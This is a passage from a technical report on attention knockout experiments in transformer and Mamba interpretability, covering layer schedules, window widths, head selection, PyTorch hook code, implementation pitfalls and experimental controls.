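Words, punctuation and special tokens belong in separate groups. Shi and colleagues found that π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-10 fell from 93.5 to 57.5 per cent when they blocked its action tokens from attending to the start marker and the newline after the instruction, but only to 86.0 per cent when they blocked the instruction's own tokens. Blocking all the text reduced success to 39.0 per cent, which alone would suggest that the robot needs to read its instruction.

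Blocking both groups lowered success by 54.5 points, more than the sum of the separate losses, 7.5 and 36.0 points. One explanation is that the newline summarises the instruction, so the model can partly make up for losing one by reading the other. The experiment can't confirm this, because the same mask also covered the start marker, an attention sink. On the other three sets of tasks, none of these masks changed success by more than 1.5 points.

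*Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how a model chooses between named options, counts the colon after an option's name as part of the name, and the closing separator as part of the text before it. This grouping works well for testing whether the model reads the name through any of its tokens, because masking the name also blocks information gathered at the colon. To test whether the colon is a summary token, the experimenter would have to mask it separately.

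### Layer schedules

Experimenters use five main schedules. In each, the query and key positions stay fixed, and only the set of masked layers varies.

| Schedule | Layers masked | What a drop means | What the schedule can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | one layer | the model needs to read the token at this layer | reading that other layers can replace |
| Sliding window | a few consecutive layers, moved along the network | it needs to read the token somewhere in the window | which layer matters, and reading that extends beyond the window |
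| Forward cumulative | 0 to k | reading after layer k is not enough | where the model normally reads, if it can catch up later |
| Reverse cumulative | k to the last | reading before layer k is not enough | whether later layers could have done the job alone |
| All layers | every layer | it needs to read the token directly at some layer | where the reading happens |

Together, the two cumulative schedules can show where reading starts and ends. Suppose a model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and its output positions get useful information from the summary token only in layers 12 to 18. The logit difference, which is the output score of the original answer minus that of an alternative, is 4.0 in the normal run and 0.5 with all layers masked. The shape of the curves depends on how the seven layers work together. Each may contribute 0.5 to the logit difference, any one may be enough, or the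 model may need all seven.

| k | Each adds 0.5: forward | Each adds 0.5: reverse | Any one is enough: forward | Any one is enough: reverse | All are needed: forward | All are needed: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 13 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 17 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
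| 18 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |

If each layer contributes, the forward curve starts to fall at k = 12 and reaches the bottom at k = 18, so either curve alone would reveal both ends of the range. If any one layer is enough, the forward curve holds until the mask reaches layer 18, the last layer that can read the token, and the reverse curve holds until the mask extends down to layer 12, the first. If the model needs all seven layers, the forward curve drops as soon as the mask reaches layer 12, and the reverse curve drops as soon as the mask includes layer 18.

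A sharp drop in one curve may therefore mark either the first useful layer or the last. The drops in the two curves together mark both layers, and their order shows how the useful layers combine. If the forward curve drops at a later layer than the reverse curve, the layers can replace one another. If it drops at an earlier layer, the model needs more than one of them, perhaps because what it reads first determines what it attends to later. If both curves drop at the same layer, the model reads from the summary token only at that layer.

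If the model can read the summary token through any one of layers 12 to 18, narrower masks can miss the dependence. Masking a single layer has no effect, and neither does masking a sliding window of five, because at least two of the seven layers stay open. Masking a window of seven has an effect only when it covers exactly layers 12 to 18.

Real curves are less tidy, and the reverse-mask curve reflects the normal run more faithfully than the forward-mask curve. With a reverse mask, everything below layer k runs as usual, so the curve measures what the output positions have normally taken in before layer k. With a forward mask, an output position reaches layer k + 1 without information it would normally have. Its altered queries may then give the summary token more attention than usual, and it may recover the missing information. The forward curve therefore ends at the last layer where the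 model can still use the token, which may be later than the last layer where it normally does.

Tarasov and colleagues ran both cumulative masks on their compression embedding, but some studies report only one. *ModaLens* (2026) uses a reverse mask on a medical vision-language model that receives an image and a written report. The study measures how often the model's answer changes when another patient's image replaces the original. Masking the report made the model more sensitive to the image, but only if the masking began at layer 22 or below.

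So the model doesn't need to read the report after layer 22. Without a forward curve, we can't tell whether layer 22 is the last layer at which the model has to read the report or the first at which reading it is enough. Blocking the question and the instruction also changed answers, but only when the block began between layers 22 and 27. A changed answer in that range might only mean that the model could no longer read the question, so *ModaLens* limits its claim about the report to layers 0 to 20.

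A comparison that takes less compute is between masking all layers and masking single layers or short windows of layers. Shi and colleagues propose that if the all-layer mask severely hurts performance but every short window has only a mild effect, the model probably reads from the summary token across many layers. A large drop from masking a narrow window instead suggests a bottleneck there.

In π0.5, both patterns appear on the LIBERO-10 tasks. Blocking the action tokens from attending to the image reduced success to 4.0 per cent at the most vulnerable layer. Blocking the text at any one layer left success close to normal, although blocking it at all layers eliminated more than half of the successes. The layers may each contribute a little, or they may be able to replace one another. Blocking one layer would have a mild effect in either case, so the cumulative curves are needed to tell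 the two apart.

A sweep is unnecessary when other evidence already points to particular layers. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with one head per layer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges, the goal and the root, and the model writes the path from root to goal. After the first layer, the model works backwards from the goal at the position that predicts the next step, covering one level of the tree per layer.

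When a path is too long for this, the model also computes parts of it at other positions, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens, and they fit the description of untrained summary tokens. A probe recovered the partial paths from the register tokens' states after layer 4 with an F1 score of about 0.93. Patching those states had little or no effect on paths of up to five steps but a clear effect on longer ones.

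To find which register tokens mattered for a given prompt, Brinkmann and colleagues stopped the final position from reading them in the last two layers. This choice fits the other evidence, since the stretches of path are in place by then. Masking both layers also stops the final position from reading a token in one layer when it is masked in the other. However, they used this mask to select register tokens, and measured the effect on predictions in the patching experiment.

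### The width of a sliding window

Geva and colleagues masked several layers at a time because information blocked at one layer may already have passed at an earlier one. They tried windows of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers. All showed the same two peaks, one for the relation and a later one for the subject, except the one-layer window in GPT-2, where blocking the relation had no significant effect. They suggest that the model processes this information over several layers. Researchers who masked only single layers could have concluded that the last position doesn't read the relation.

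Wider windows produced larger drops throughout. Some of the increase may come from blocking more of the model's reading from the summary token, but a wider window also prevents the model from using the text normally. A larger drop alone is therefore no reason to prefer a wider window. To separate the two effects, the experimenter needs to mask a control token, one with no special role, in the same layers.

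*From Senses to Decisions* (2026), a study of models that process sound and video, compares windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers on a speaker recognition task. Windows of one and three layers gave shallow, noisy drops. With eleven, the drop from blocking the question spread over so many layers that its last layer was no longer visible. Seven and nine both gave clear results, but the study uses seven because nine tended to blur the end of the drop and would cover nearly a third of the 28 layers in the larger models.

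Other recent studies use narrower windows. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) removes image-to-text attention in five consecutive layers at a time. Zhang and colleagues use three layers by default and find that other widths slightly change the size of the effects but not the conclusions. Shi and colleagues report results for three, five and seven layers side by side. Since models differ in depth, the share of layers masked is easier to compare across models than the number. Geva and colleagues' windows covered just under a fifth of each model. For a new experiment, reasonable widths to try are about a tenth and about a fifth of the layers, or three and seven layers in a 32-layer model. If the two widths give different locations for the reading, the report should include both results.

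The window can move more than one layer at a time. *Deneb-Vritra* masks four layers and moves the window by two, and also runs an all-layer mask. In a 32-layer model, the windows take 15 runs per prompt instead of 29, and every layer except the first two and last two is still in two windows. If masking layers 8–11 and 10–13 causes a drop but masking 6–9 and 12–15 does not, layers 10 and 11 are the most likely place for the model to read the summary token.

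A window centred near either end of the network covers fewer layers. A five-layer window centred on layer 0 would include only layers 0, 1 and 2, so a smaller effect there may reflect the smaller mask. The safest way to identify a window is to give its first and last layers and state whether numbering starts at zero, as in *Deneb-Vritra*, or at one, as in the path-finding study.

### All heads or a chosen few

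Geva and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and *Deneb-Vritra* all block every head in the masked layers. This is the better default for testing whether output positions read a summary token. If the mask covers only some heads, the others can still read the token, so a null result is weak evidence that the output positions don't use it.

Once the all-head mask has shown an effect, masking fewer heads can identify which ones are responsible. It also does less general damage because the other heads keep their normal attention. The usual procedure is to score every head, mask those with the highest scores, and compare the result with masking the same number of random heads.

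Zhang and colleagues tested the heads that steer Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards the source named in the instruction. They scored each head by how far its output at the instruction tokens favoured the answer that the instruction called for, then blocked the top-scoring heads by zeroing their whole output at those tokens. When they blocked the top 40 heads, about 5 per cent of the total, the model followed instructions to rely on the text around 60 per cent less often. Blocking 40 random heads had little effect. Blocking the top 30 lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 68.3 to 66.9. However, zeroing a head's whole output removes what the head reads from every token. To show that the heads matter because they read one particular token, the experimenter would have to mask only the edges to that token.

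Masking random heads as a comparison controls for the number of heads masked, but not for how the experimenter chose the heads being tested. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, and some will look important by chance. Suppose that no head matters, but each head's measured average effect on the logit difference includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ten highest scores would average about 0.13. If the effects add up, masking those ten heads on the same prompts would lower the logit difference by about 1.3, while masking ten random heads would not change it on average. Masking the ten highest-scoring heads on new prompts would also have an expected effect of zero.

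An experimenter should choose the heads on one set of prompts, fix their number, and then measure the drop once on another set. The two sets should not share names, facts or templates, or quirks of the first set will carry over to the second. An effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but selecting and testing on the same prompts can still exaggerate a real effect. Likewise, an experimenter who tries 29 windows of layers and reports the one with the largest drop should measure that drop again on prompts not used to choose it.

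## Writing the mask in code and checking that it works

Once the experimenter has chosen the positions, layers and heads, the mask takes about thirty lines of code. Many mistakes in this code raise no error. The model still writes fluent text, and the faulty result looks like an ordinary drop in performance or null result. The code therefore needs to be tested before anyone interprets the results.

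### A complete example

The code below tests whether Llama-3.2-1B reads from the newline after an answer when it states its confidence. It uses PyTorch, a neural network library, and Transformers, Hugging Face's library of language models. The code follows Transformers 5.12, and the PyTorch behaviour described here is that of version 2.14 (PyTorch, 2026).

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

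name = "meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, attn_implementation="eager").eval()

text = "Capital of France: Paris\nConfidence (0-100):"
inputs = tok(text, return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
s = inputs.char_to_token(text.index("\n"))
n_prompt, n_new = inputs.input_ids.shape[1], 4

n_heads, n_max = model.config.num_attention_heads, n_prompt + n_new
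cut = torch.zeros(1, n_heads, n_max, n_max,
                  dtype=model.dtype, device=model.device)
cut[:, :, n_prompt - 1:, s] = float("-inf")

def edit_mask(module, args, kwargs):
    mask = kwargs["attention_mask"]
    assert mask is not None and mask.is_floating_point()
    q, k = mask.shape[-2:]
    kwargs["attention_mask"] = mask + cut[:, :, k - q:k, :k]
    return args, kwargs

handles = [model.model.layers[i].self_attn.register_forward_pre_hook(
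    edit_mask, with_kwargs=True) for i in range(6, 9)]
try:
    out = model.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=n_new, do_sample=False)
finally:
    for h in handles:
        h.remove()
```

The first block loads the tokeniser and the model. The "eager" setting selects the plain attention calculation, which builds the whole table of logits, adds the mask and applies the softmax. Calling `eval()` turns off dropout, which randomly zeroes numbers during training.

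The second block prepares the prompt. It uses `char_to_token` to find the token that contains the newline. Counting tokens by hand can give the wrong position, because the tokeniser may add a start marker or merge the newline with the character before it. The block also records the prompt's length and limits the answer to four tokens.

The third block builds the mask, `cut`, with dimensions (batch, heads, queries, keys). Its entries start at 0, which leaves a logit unchanged. The last line of the block writes −∞ into the newline's column in every row from the last prompt position onwards, which has index `n_prompt - 1` because Python counts from zero. To mask only heads 3 and 7, the experimenter would replace the second colon with `[3, 7]`. If a batch has several prompts, `cut` needs one slice per prompt, with −∞ in the column of that prompt's summary token.

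`edit_mask` is a pre-hook, a function that PyTorch calls just before a module runs. The Transformers library passes each attention module a mask that already includes the causal mask, and the pre-hook adds `cut` to it. The assertion stops the run if the mask is missing or boolean.

`q` and `k` are the numbers of queries and keys in the current pass. Both equal the prompt's length while the model processes the prompt. After that, the model processes one new token at a time, so `q` is 1 and `k` grows with each token. The slice `k - q:k` selects the rows of `cut` that belong to the current queries.

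The last code block attaches the hook to layers 6, 7 and 8 and generates an answer without random sampling. It then removes the hooks, even if the run fails, because any hook left in place would also mask the next baseline run.

### Other places to put the mask

A pre-hook can treat each layer differently and needs no changes to the model's own code. If the mask covers every layer, passing it to the model as an input is simpler. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the model accepts a four-dimensional mask and uses it unchanged. That mask has to include the causal part as well as the knockout. In its documented shape, (batch, 1, queries, keys), it applies to all heads.

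Some interpretability libraries let the experimenter edit the logits directly. TransformerLens has a hook point for this in every layer, just before the softmax. In candle_mi, a Rust library, the experimenter lists layers, heads and edges, and the code in *intervention.rs* builds a table of zeros and −∞ to add to the logits.

Library shortcuts may cut more than a read-side mask should. The `to_position` option in candle_mi removes a token's column from every row, so it also stops later prompt tokens from reading the summary token and the summary token from attending to itself. A separate function in the library reports positions outside the text as errors. Without that check, the code that builds the mask skips edges involving those positions, and the run continues with no knockout.

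The third place is a rewritten attention function, which Transformers lets users register under a new name. Hugging Face warns that they must also register a mask function under the same name. Otherwise the library passes no mask, and the model may lose its causal mask without any error. The contributor who added this warning in Hugging Face's *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions* had changed a minor detail of the attention code in a recent project and found that "the model starts to cheat" by attending to later tokens. In a knockout experiment, both the baseline and the masked run would have this fault, so comparing them would not reveal it.

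### Masks that do nothing or do the opposite

The plain calculation is slow, so most models run on fused kernels, which combine several steps of attention into one. FlashAttention, for example, works through the text in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights, so a hook can't edit it. Editing the weights that an eager module returns doesn't change the module's output either, because the module has already used them to compute it.

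The kernels also accept different kinds of mask. In Transformers, eager attention takes only a numeric mask. SDPA, PyTorch's built-in attention function and the default in Transformers, takes numeric or boolean masks. FlashAttention-2 takes only a two-dimensional padding mask, and FlexAttention needs its own format. An experimenter who wants a fused kernel and a mask over arbitrary edges should start with SDPA.

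With SDPA, however, a hook can accidentally remove the causal mask. The older Transformers code reproduced in Hugging Face's *attn mask utils* passes no mask to SDPA when the prompt has no padding. PyTorch can apply the causal mask itself if the caller sets a flag, but according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, setting both the flag and a mask causes an error, so a caller that supplies a mask has to leave the flag off. If a hook receives no mask and supplies one that contains only the knockout, tokens can read text that comes after them. The assertion in the example guards against this.

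The flag is also unsafe in hand-written code that uses a cache, because PyTorch aligns the causal triangle with the top left corner of the table. With one new query and 50 keys, the new token could read only the first key.

According to a forum answer, *Causal masking hint*, the fused path in PyTorch's older attention module, `MultiheadAttention`, can override a mask passed by hand when the caller requests no attention weights and gives no padding mask.

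A mask can also be inverted by mistake. In a true-or-false mask for SDPA, True means that the query may read the key, but in the padding mask for `MultiheadAttention`, True means that the query may not read the key. Hugging Face's *In Llama4 fix wrongly inverted causal attention mask when using SDPA implementation* repaired code that had inverted a numerical mask while converting it to a true-or-false one. Blocked entries held a huge negative number, which became True, and open entries held 0, which became False.

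A related mistake is to use 1 for open and 0 for blocked in a numeric mask. The model adds these values to the logits, so the 0 blocks nothing. Adding 1 multiplies a key's unnormalised attention weight by e, about 2.7, so the experiment tests a mild change in attention across the text.

### Generation with a cache

When a model writes an answer, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so each step processes only the newest token. A mask applied only while the model processes the prompt covers the first answer token but none of the later ones.

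Hugging Face builds masks for generation in a separate function, which a user can override. For interventions that change attention weights, candle_mi has a function that checks whether all the affected queries lie within the prompt. The program can intervene once and reuse the cached result for every later step only if they do. An intervention on the positions of answer tokens fails this check.

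The cache can also save a lot of computation. A read-side mask changes nothing before the last prompt position, so the experimenter can process the earlier tokens once and use a copy of that cache for every layer window. Each condition needs a fresh copy because the model adds entries to the cache as it runs. The last prompt token has to run again under each mask, because any keys and values already cached for it come from a run in which it could read the summary token.

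### Shifted positions, layers and windows

A batch of prompts with different lengths needs padding, and for generation the padding usually goes on the left. If a 20-token prompt gets five padding tokens, the token at index 12 moves to index 17. A mask on column 12 would block the token originally at index 7. Printing the token at the masked index for every prompt reveals this error.

Layer numbers are just as easy to get wrong. PyTorch counts a model's layers from 0, but *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) counts from 1, so its layer 6 is `layers[5]`. The Transformers library can also return the states from every layer, but that list starts with the token vectors before any layer has run, so entry 6 is the input to `layers[6]`, not its output. A range from 6 to 8 covers three layers in candle_mi but two in Python.

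In some models, certain layers use a sliding window, in which each token can read only the most recent part of the text. If the window is 1,024 tokens long and the summary token is 3,000 tokens back, these layers can't read it directly, so masking it there changes nothing. This null result is no evidence about whether the model uses the token. The experimenter should count how many of the masked layers could have read the token without the mask.

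The example code assumes that key number 12 is the token at position 12. This holds for full attention with a cache that grows by one entry per token. It fails if a sliding-window layer discards old keys or if the program reserves a fixed-length cache in advance. The mask functions in the Transformers library take separate offsets for queries and keys, and a hook that handles these cases needs them too.

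### Rows with no keys left

If the mask removes every key that a query can read, the softmax divides by zero and the result is undefined. Output positions rarely have this problem, since each can read itself. It arises when the experimenter masks a whole row, when padding leaves a position with no real token to read, or when the mask covers the first token's column in every row, because the first token can read only itself. The last case is easy to overlook in a control experiment.

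Suppose a text has five tokens and the experimenter masks the first token's column in every row. The result in the first row depends on how the code represents a blocked key.

| Entries in the first row | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ for all five keys | ordinary softmax | NaN, "not a number" |
| −∞ for all five keys | current SDPA | the head's output is 0 |
| −10⁹ in place of all five logits | ordinary softmax | weight 0.2 on every token, including four later ones |
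| −∞ for the first key, about −3.4 × 10³⁸ for the other four | ordinary softmax | weight 0.25 on each of the four later tokens |

A NaN is the least harmful of these because it is easy to notice. In the plain calculation, one NaN state gives a NaN key at the next layer, and every query computes a logit with that key. The causal mask doesn't prevent this, since NaN plus −∞ is still NaN. After one more layer, the NaN has usually spread to all positions.

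PyTorch's *Add a private _safe_softmax* changed SDPA to return 0 for fully masked rows. This prevents NaNs but can hide a faulty mask. The reference code in PyTorch's documentation still uses an ordinary softmax, so anyone who copies it will get NaN where the built-in function gives 0.

The third row shows the risk of using a large negative number instead of −∞. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so five equal logits give five equal weights, however negative they are. In PyTorch's demonstration, four entries of −1,000,000 each get a weight of 0.25.

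Adding −1,000,000 to the logits is worse than replacing them with it. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers of that size are a sixteenth apart, so the original differences between logits mostly survive. The row then gets nearly the same weights as it would with no mask, including weights on future tokens. In 16-bit floating point (float16), −1,000,000 is out of range and becomes −∞, which causes the NaN again.

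The case in the last row of the table can occur with the example code. A copy of older Hugging Face Transformers code fills the causal mask with −3.4028 × 10³⁸, the lowest 32-bit floating-point number, rather than −∞. If a knockout then sets every permitted key to −∞, future tokens have the highest remaining logits and receive all of the query's attention, without raising an error. The lowest value in the mask shows whether the installed version works this way.

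As long as a row keeps one unmasked key, −∞ and a very large negative number have the same effect, because both give a weight of exactly 0. The simplest precaution is to check that every real token has at least one key left. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) blocked all image tokens from attending to the tokens of one class, so the tokens of that class could not attend even to themselves. Those tokens still had keys left because the prompt's system tokens came before the image.

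Padding needs separate treatment because combining it with the causal mask can leave a token with nothing to attend to. The batched Qwen3 code discussed in *Nothing to attend to after combining the causal mask and the padding* replaces −∞ with −10⁹, then sets the masked weights to 0 after the softmax and renormalises the rest. Running one prompt at a time avoids the problem.

### Shared keys and deletion from the cache

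When heads share keys and values (grouped-query attention), the mask still needs one slice per query head, because each head has its own logits. Qwen3-8B has eight shared sets, and PyTorch repeats each set four times in a row, so heads 0 to 3 use the first set. The mask slices must follow the same order. If the code repeats the eight slices as a block, the mask has the right shape, but a mask meant for the first set covers heads 0, 8, 16 and 24.

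The experimenter can also delete the summary token's key and value from the cache. For every later query, this is equivalent to masking the token, because the softmax runs only over the remaining keys. Deletion works with any kernel, including those that don't accept a detailed mask. The experimenter runs the prompt up to, but not including, its last token, deletes the entry, and then runs the last token.

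Deletion is less precise than a mask, however, because it affects all query heads that share the key. It also makes the cache one entry shorter, so a library that works out the next token's position from the cache length will be off by one unless the experimenter supplies the position. A mask is usually simpler for a layer window, because deleting the entry in only some layers leaves the model with caches of different lengths, which a single mask for the whole model no longer fits.

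If a token's cached key is set to zero, the softmax still gives the token weight. Its logit becomes 0, which may be higher than the logits of other tokens.

### Layers without a softmax

Linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba have no softmax to turn −∞ into a weight of 0. In Mamba, expanding the updates of the carried state step by step gives the output at position t as a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. The contribution from token s is

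Cₜ (Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ ⋯ Aₛ₊₁) Bₛ cₛ

Here cₛ is the token's input to the recurrence, Bₛ determines what it writes into the state, the A terms determine how much survives until position t, and Cₜ determines what position t reads out. This works like an entry in an attention table. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, remove an edge by setting that entry to zero. The other entries at that layer stay the same, so this corresponds to zeroing an attention weight after the softmax without renormalising. The usual Mamba-2 code never computes the table, so they had to rewrite the layer to build it.

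Endy and colleagues tested the method on 672 facts that all the compared models had completed correctly, using windows of nine layers. In both Mamba and GPT-2, blocking the last position from reading the subject lowered the probability of the right answer in the later middle layers. But in Mamba-1, cutting the last position's edge to itself in the final nine layers raised that probability to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They don't explain this.

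Sen Sharma and colleagues had tried to remove single edges in Mamba-2.8b a year earlier and found that information leaked. Before the recurrence, a convolution mixes each token with the three before it, so the inputs at positions s + 1, s + 2 and s + 3 also contain information from token s. A nonlinear step makes that information hard to subtract exactly. After they removed only the edge from s, the model could often still use information from that token when copying text or recalling facts.

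Sen Sharma and colleagues then blocked the token for all later positions at once by replacing its input to the convolution with the mean over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text. They tested 700 facts, blocking the subject in windows of ten layers. This reduced the probability of the answer when the window was in the early layers, and again when it was around layers 43 to 48. But the method also changes the tokens between the subject and the last position, so they could not say what the last position itself reads.

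The two results are compatible. Endy and colleagues blocked every subject token over nine layers and found clear drops, which a partial leak would not prevent. The leak matters more with one summary token because the three tokens after it may carry the same information to the output, so cutting the single edge is informative only if it causes a drop. Blocking the mean-replaced token for all later positions is a safer way to test whether anything after the summary token uses it.

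candle_mi offers a similar intervention for RWKV-6, another recurrent model. It skips the state update at the chosen token, which hides the token from all later ones. In a hybrid model, the experimenter has to combine an intervention of this kind with a mask in the attention layers.

### Tests to run first

Most of these tests take one or two runs on a short prompt. Their results are easiest to interpret in 32-bit precision, where rounding errors are small.

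| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Print the token at the masked index for every prompt | the intended summary token |
| Attach the hooks with a mask of zeros | the same output scores as without hooks |
| Read the summary token's weight in the masked rows | exactly 0 in the masked layers and heads |
| Compare the unmasked rows at the first masked layer | the same weights as in the normal run |
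| Compare the other weights in a masked row at that layer | each divided by 1 − aₛ, with a sum of 1 |
| Compare the states before the first output position | the same in every layer |
| Change the last token of the text | no change at any earlier position |
| Generate an answer with the cache, then process the prompt and answer in one pass | the same output scores for every answer token |
| Cut the summary token off from all later positions in every layer and head, then replace it with another token | no change at any later position |

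With the eager setting, the model can return its attention weights, so the third and fourth tests take only a few lines. In this code, `clean` comes from a run without hooks and `masked` from a run with them:

```python
# run once without the hooks (clean) and once with them (masked):
# result = model(**inputs, output_attentions=True)

a, b = clean.attentions[6], masked.attentions[6]
assert (b[:, :, -1, s] == 0).all()
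torch.testing.assert_close(b[:, :, :-1], a[:, :, :-1])
```

The test with a mask of zeros may show small differences when the model uses SDPA, because PyTorch chooses a kernel based on the inputs and different kernels round differently. If adding a mask changes the kernel, the run with a mask of zeros is the better baseline because it uses the same kernel as the knockout. A hook that does nothing also passes this test, so the test is not enough by itself.

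The comparison between cached generation and a single pass needs at least two answer tokens. The first token's scores come from the prompt pass, so they match even if the mask is missing during generation. The error would first appear in the second token's scores.

The replacement test is the most thorough because it depends only on the model's output. It works with fused kernels that don't return attention weights, and it catches inverted masks, shifted columns and missing layers. The replacement token must occupy exactly one position so the rest of the text does not move. In a transformer, if the mask cuts every edge to the summary token, the replacement should not change the output at any later position. In Mamba or a hybrid model, any change that remains directly measures how much information still gets past the intervention.

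## Controls, measures and a worked set of conditions

Masking any token does some damage, whatever the token holds, so a drop in accuracy means little without a comparison. Suppose masking the newline after an answer lowers accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent. If masking a comma a few words earlier lowers it to 81 per cent, the drop is no evidence that the newline has a special role. If masking the comma only lowers it to 89 per cent, the newline probably has a special role.

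### What to compare a drop with

Each of four comparisons deals with a different alternative explanation.

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mask a token next to the summary token | any mask in this part of the text does the same damage | the neighbour may receive much less attention |
| Mask a token with a similar attention weight | the drop comes from redistributed attention | the control token may hold useful information too |
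| Mask the same number of random heads in the same layers | cutting that many heads does the same damage, whichever they are | random sets can differ widely |
| Remove the information from the input | the model can answer without the information | the new input may differ in other ways |

A neighbouring token is nearly the same distance from the output positions as the summary token, but masking it controls poorly for renormalisation if it receives much less attention than the summary token. The neighbour may also hold some of the same information, in which case part of the drop from masking it comes from losing that information.

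To find a control token with about the same attention weight as the summary token, the experimenter runs the model unmasked and averages the attention each token receives from the output positions across the layers and heads to be masked. If no single token has a similar weight, several tokens with the same total weight can be masked together. An attention sink makes a poor control because masking it can itself impair the model. Ideally, the experimenter masks several control tokens, one at a time, and reports the range of performance drops.

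A control can also block attention to the same token from a different position. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) studies how models link an item in a scenario to one of the cultural identities offered as answers. It blocks attention from the matching identity to the item and, as a control, from a non-matching identity to the same item.

If the mask covers only selected heads, the natural control is to mask random heads instead. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) searched the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B for heads that attend to the part of an image a question is about. They blocked 100 such heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the right answer to multiple-choice questions fell. They also applied each mask with a photograph that didn't show the answer, and subtracted that drop from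 the drop with the right photograph. General damage from the mask should be about equal with either photograph, so the subtraction should cancel it out.

For two of their twelve ways of selecting heads, the remaining drop was 0.116 and 0.126. They compared each with 250 random sets with the same number of heads in every layer, whose drops averaged 0.002 and −0.001. The 100 heads that attended most to images scored −0.002, so a high attention weight did not explain the effect.

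A single random set of heads would have been a weak comparison. In *Inherited Heads*, Das (2026) redirected attention in sets of heads to make speech-processing models describe a chosen speaker. Five random sets with matching layers differed in accuracy by up to 0.642 on one model and by only 0.025 on another. When random sets vary as much as they did on the first model, comparing against only one can even reverse the apparent direction of the effect.

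The last comparison sets the scale for the others. If a model gets 90 per cent of the answers right normally, 70 per cent with the mask, and 25 per cent when the relevant text is missing, then the mask removes 20 of the 65 percentage points that depend on the text, or 31 per cent. If the masked score were 10 per cent, well below the score without the text, the mask would be doing harm beyond removing information.

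The replacement text should have the same number of tokens as the original, so that all other tokens keep their positions. *Back to the Question* applies the same principle to distracting images. Adding five distracting images lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 points across three models, while adding five black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2. Most of the drop therefore came from what the images showed rather than from the longer input.

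### The four basic conditions

Masking only the summary token does not show whether the model also reads the source tokens directly, even if the resulting drop is well controlled. To test this, the experimenter runs the same prompts in four conditions: no mask, summary token masked, source tokens masked, and both masked. When only the source tokens are masked, the summary token can still read them, so their information can reach the output through the summary token.

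Suppose a prompt contains a question with four options, then a paragraph with the answer, a summary token directly after the paragraph, and the word "Answer:". The model gets 90 per cent right. With an unrelated paragraph it gets 25 per cent, as it would by guessing. The masks apply to every position after the summary token, in all layers, so no token between the summary token and the model's answer can pass the information on. Masking control tokens lowers accuracy by one to three percentage points. All the accuracies in the table are invented.

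| What the output positions do | No mask | Summary masked | Sources masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only the summary | 90% | 26% | 88% | 25% |
| Read only the sources | 90% | 89% | 26% | 25% |
| Can use either | 90% | 87% | 88% | 25% |
| Need both | 90% | 27% | 26% | 25% |

If the model can use either the summary token or the original text, the two single masks lower the score by 3 and 2 points, but the double mask lowers it by 65. An experimenter who masked only the summary token would conclude that the model doesn't use it. If the model needs both, the single masks lower the score by 63 and 64 points, almost as much as the double mask. The model might need both if it used the summary token to find the right sentence and then read the answer from that sentence.

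Real results are often mixed. With accuracies of 90, 75, 60 and 25 per cent, the double mask lowers accuracy by more than the two single masks combined (65 points against 45), so the model can partly compensate for losing either the summary token or the sources by reading the other. If accuracy instead stayed near 90 per cent in all four conditions but fell to 25 per cent with the unrelated paragraph, that would mean the model needs the paragraph and gets its contents by a route the masks left open.

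Each mask needs a control that masks the same number of tokens. Masking a 40-token paragraph removes far more attention edges than masking one newline, so its control should mask 40 other tokens that receive a similar total attention weight.

### Masking the write side

A read-side mask removes everything the summary token supplies, including whatever it supplies just by being a newline. A write-side mask targets only what the token gathers from its sources. If both masks cause the same drop, the output probably depends on what the token gathered from them. If only the read-side mask causes a drop, the output may depend on something else from the token, or the write-side mask may have started after the token had already gathered the information.

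In the invented example, a write-side mask would lower accuracy to about 25 per cent if the model read only the summary, and leave it near 90 per cent if the model read only the sources. If the model could use either, the write-side mask alone would have little effect, so the experimenter would have to combine it with the mask that hides the sources from later positions.

The choice of layers matters more on the write side, because the token has to gather the information before other positions can use it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Label Words are Anchors* with few-shot prompts, which give a model worked examples, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", before the real question. They hypothesized that a label word such as "Positive" gathers information about its example in early layers, and that the last position of the prompt reads it in later ones. In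 this report's terms, the label word is a summary token, and the text of the example contains its source tokens.

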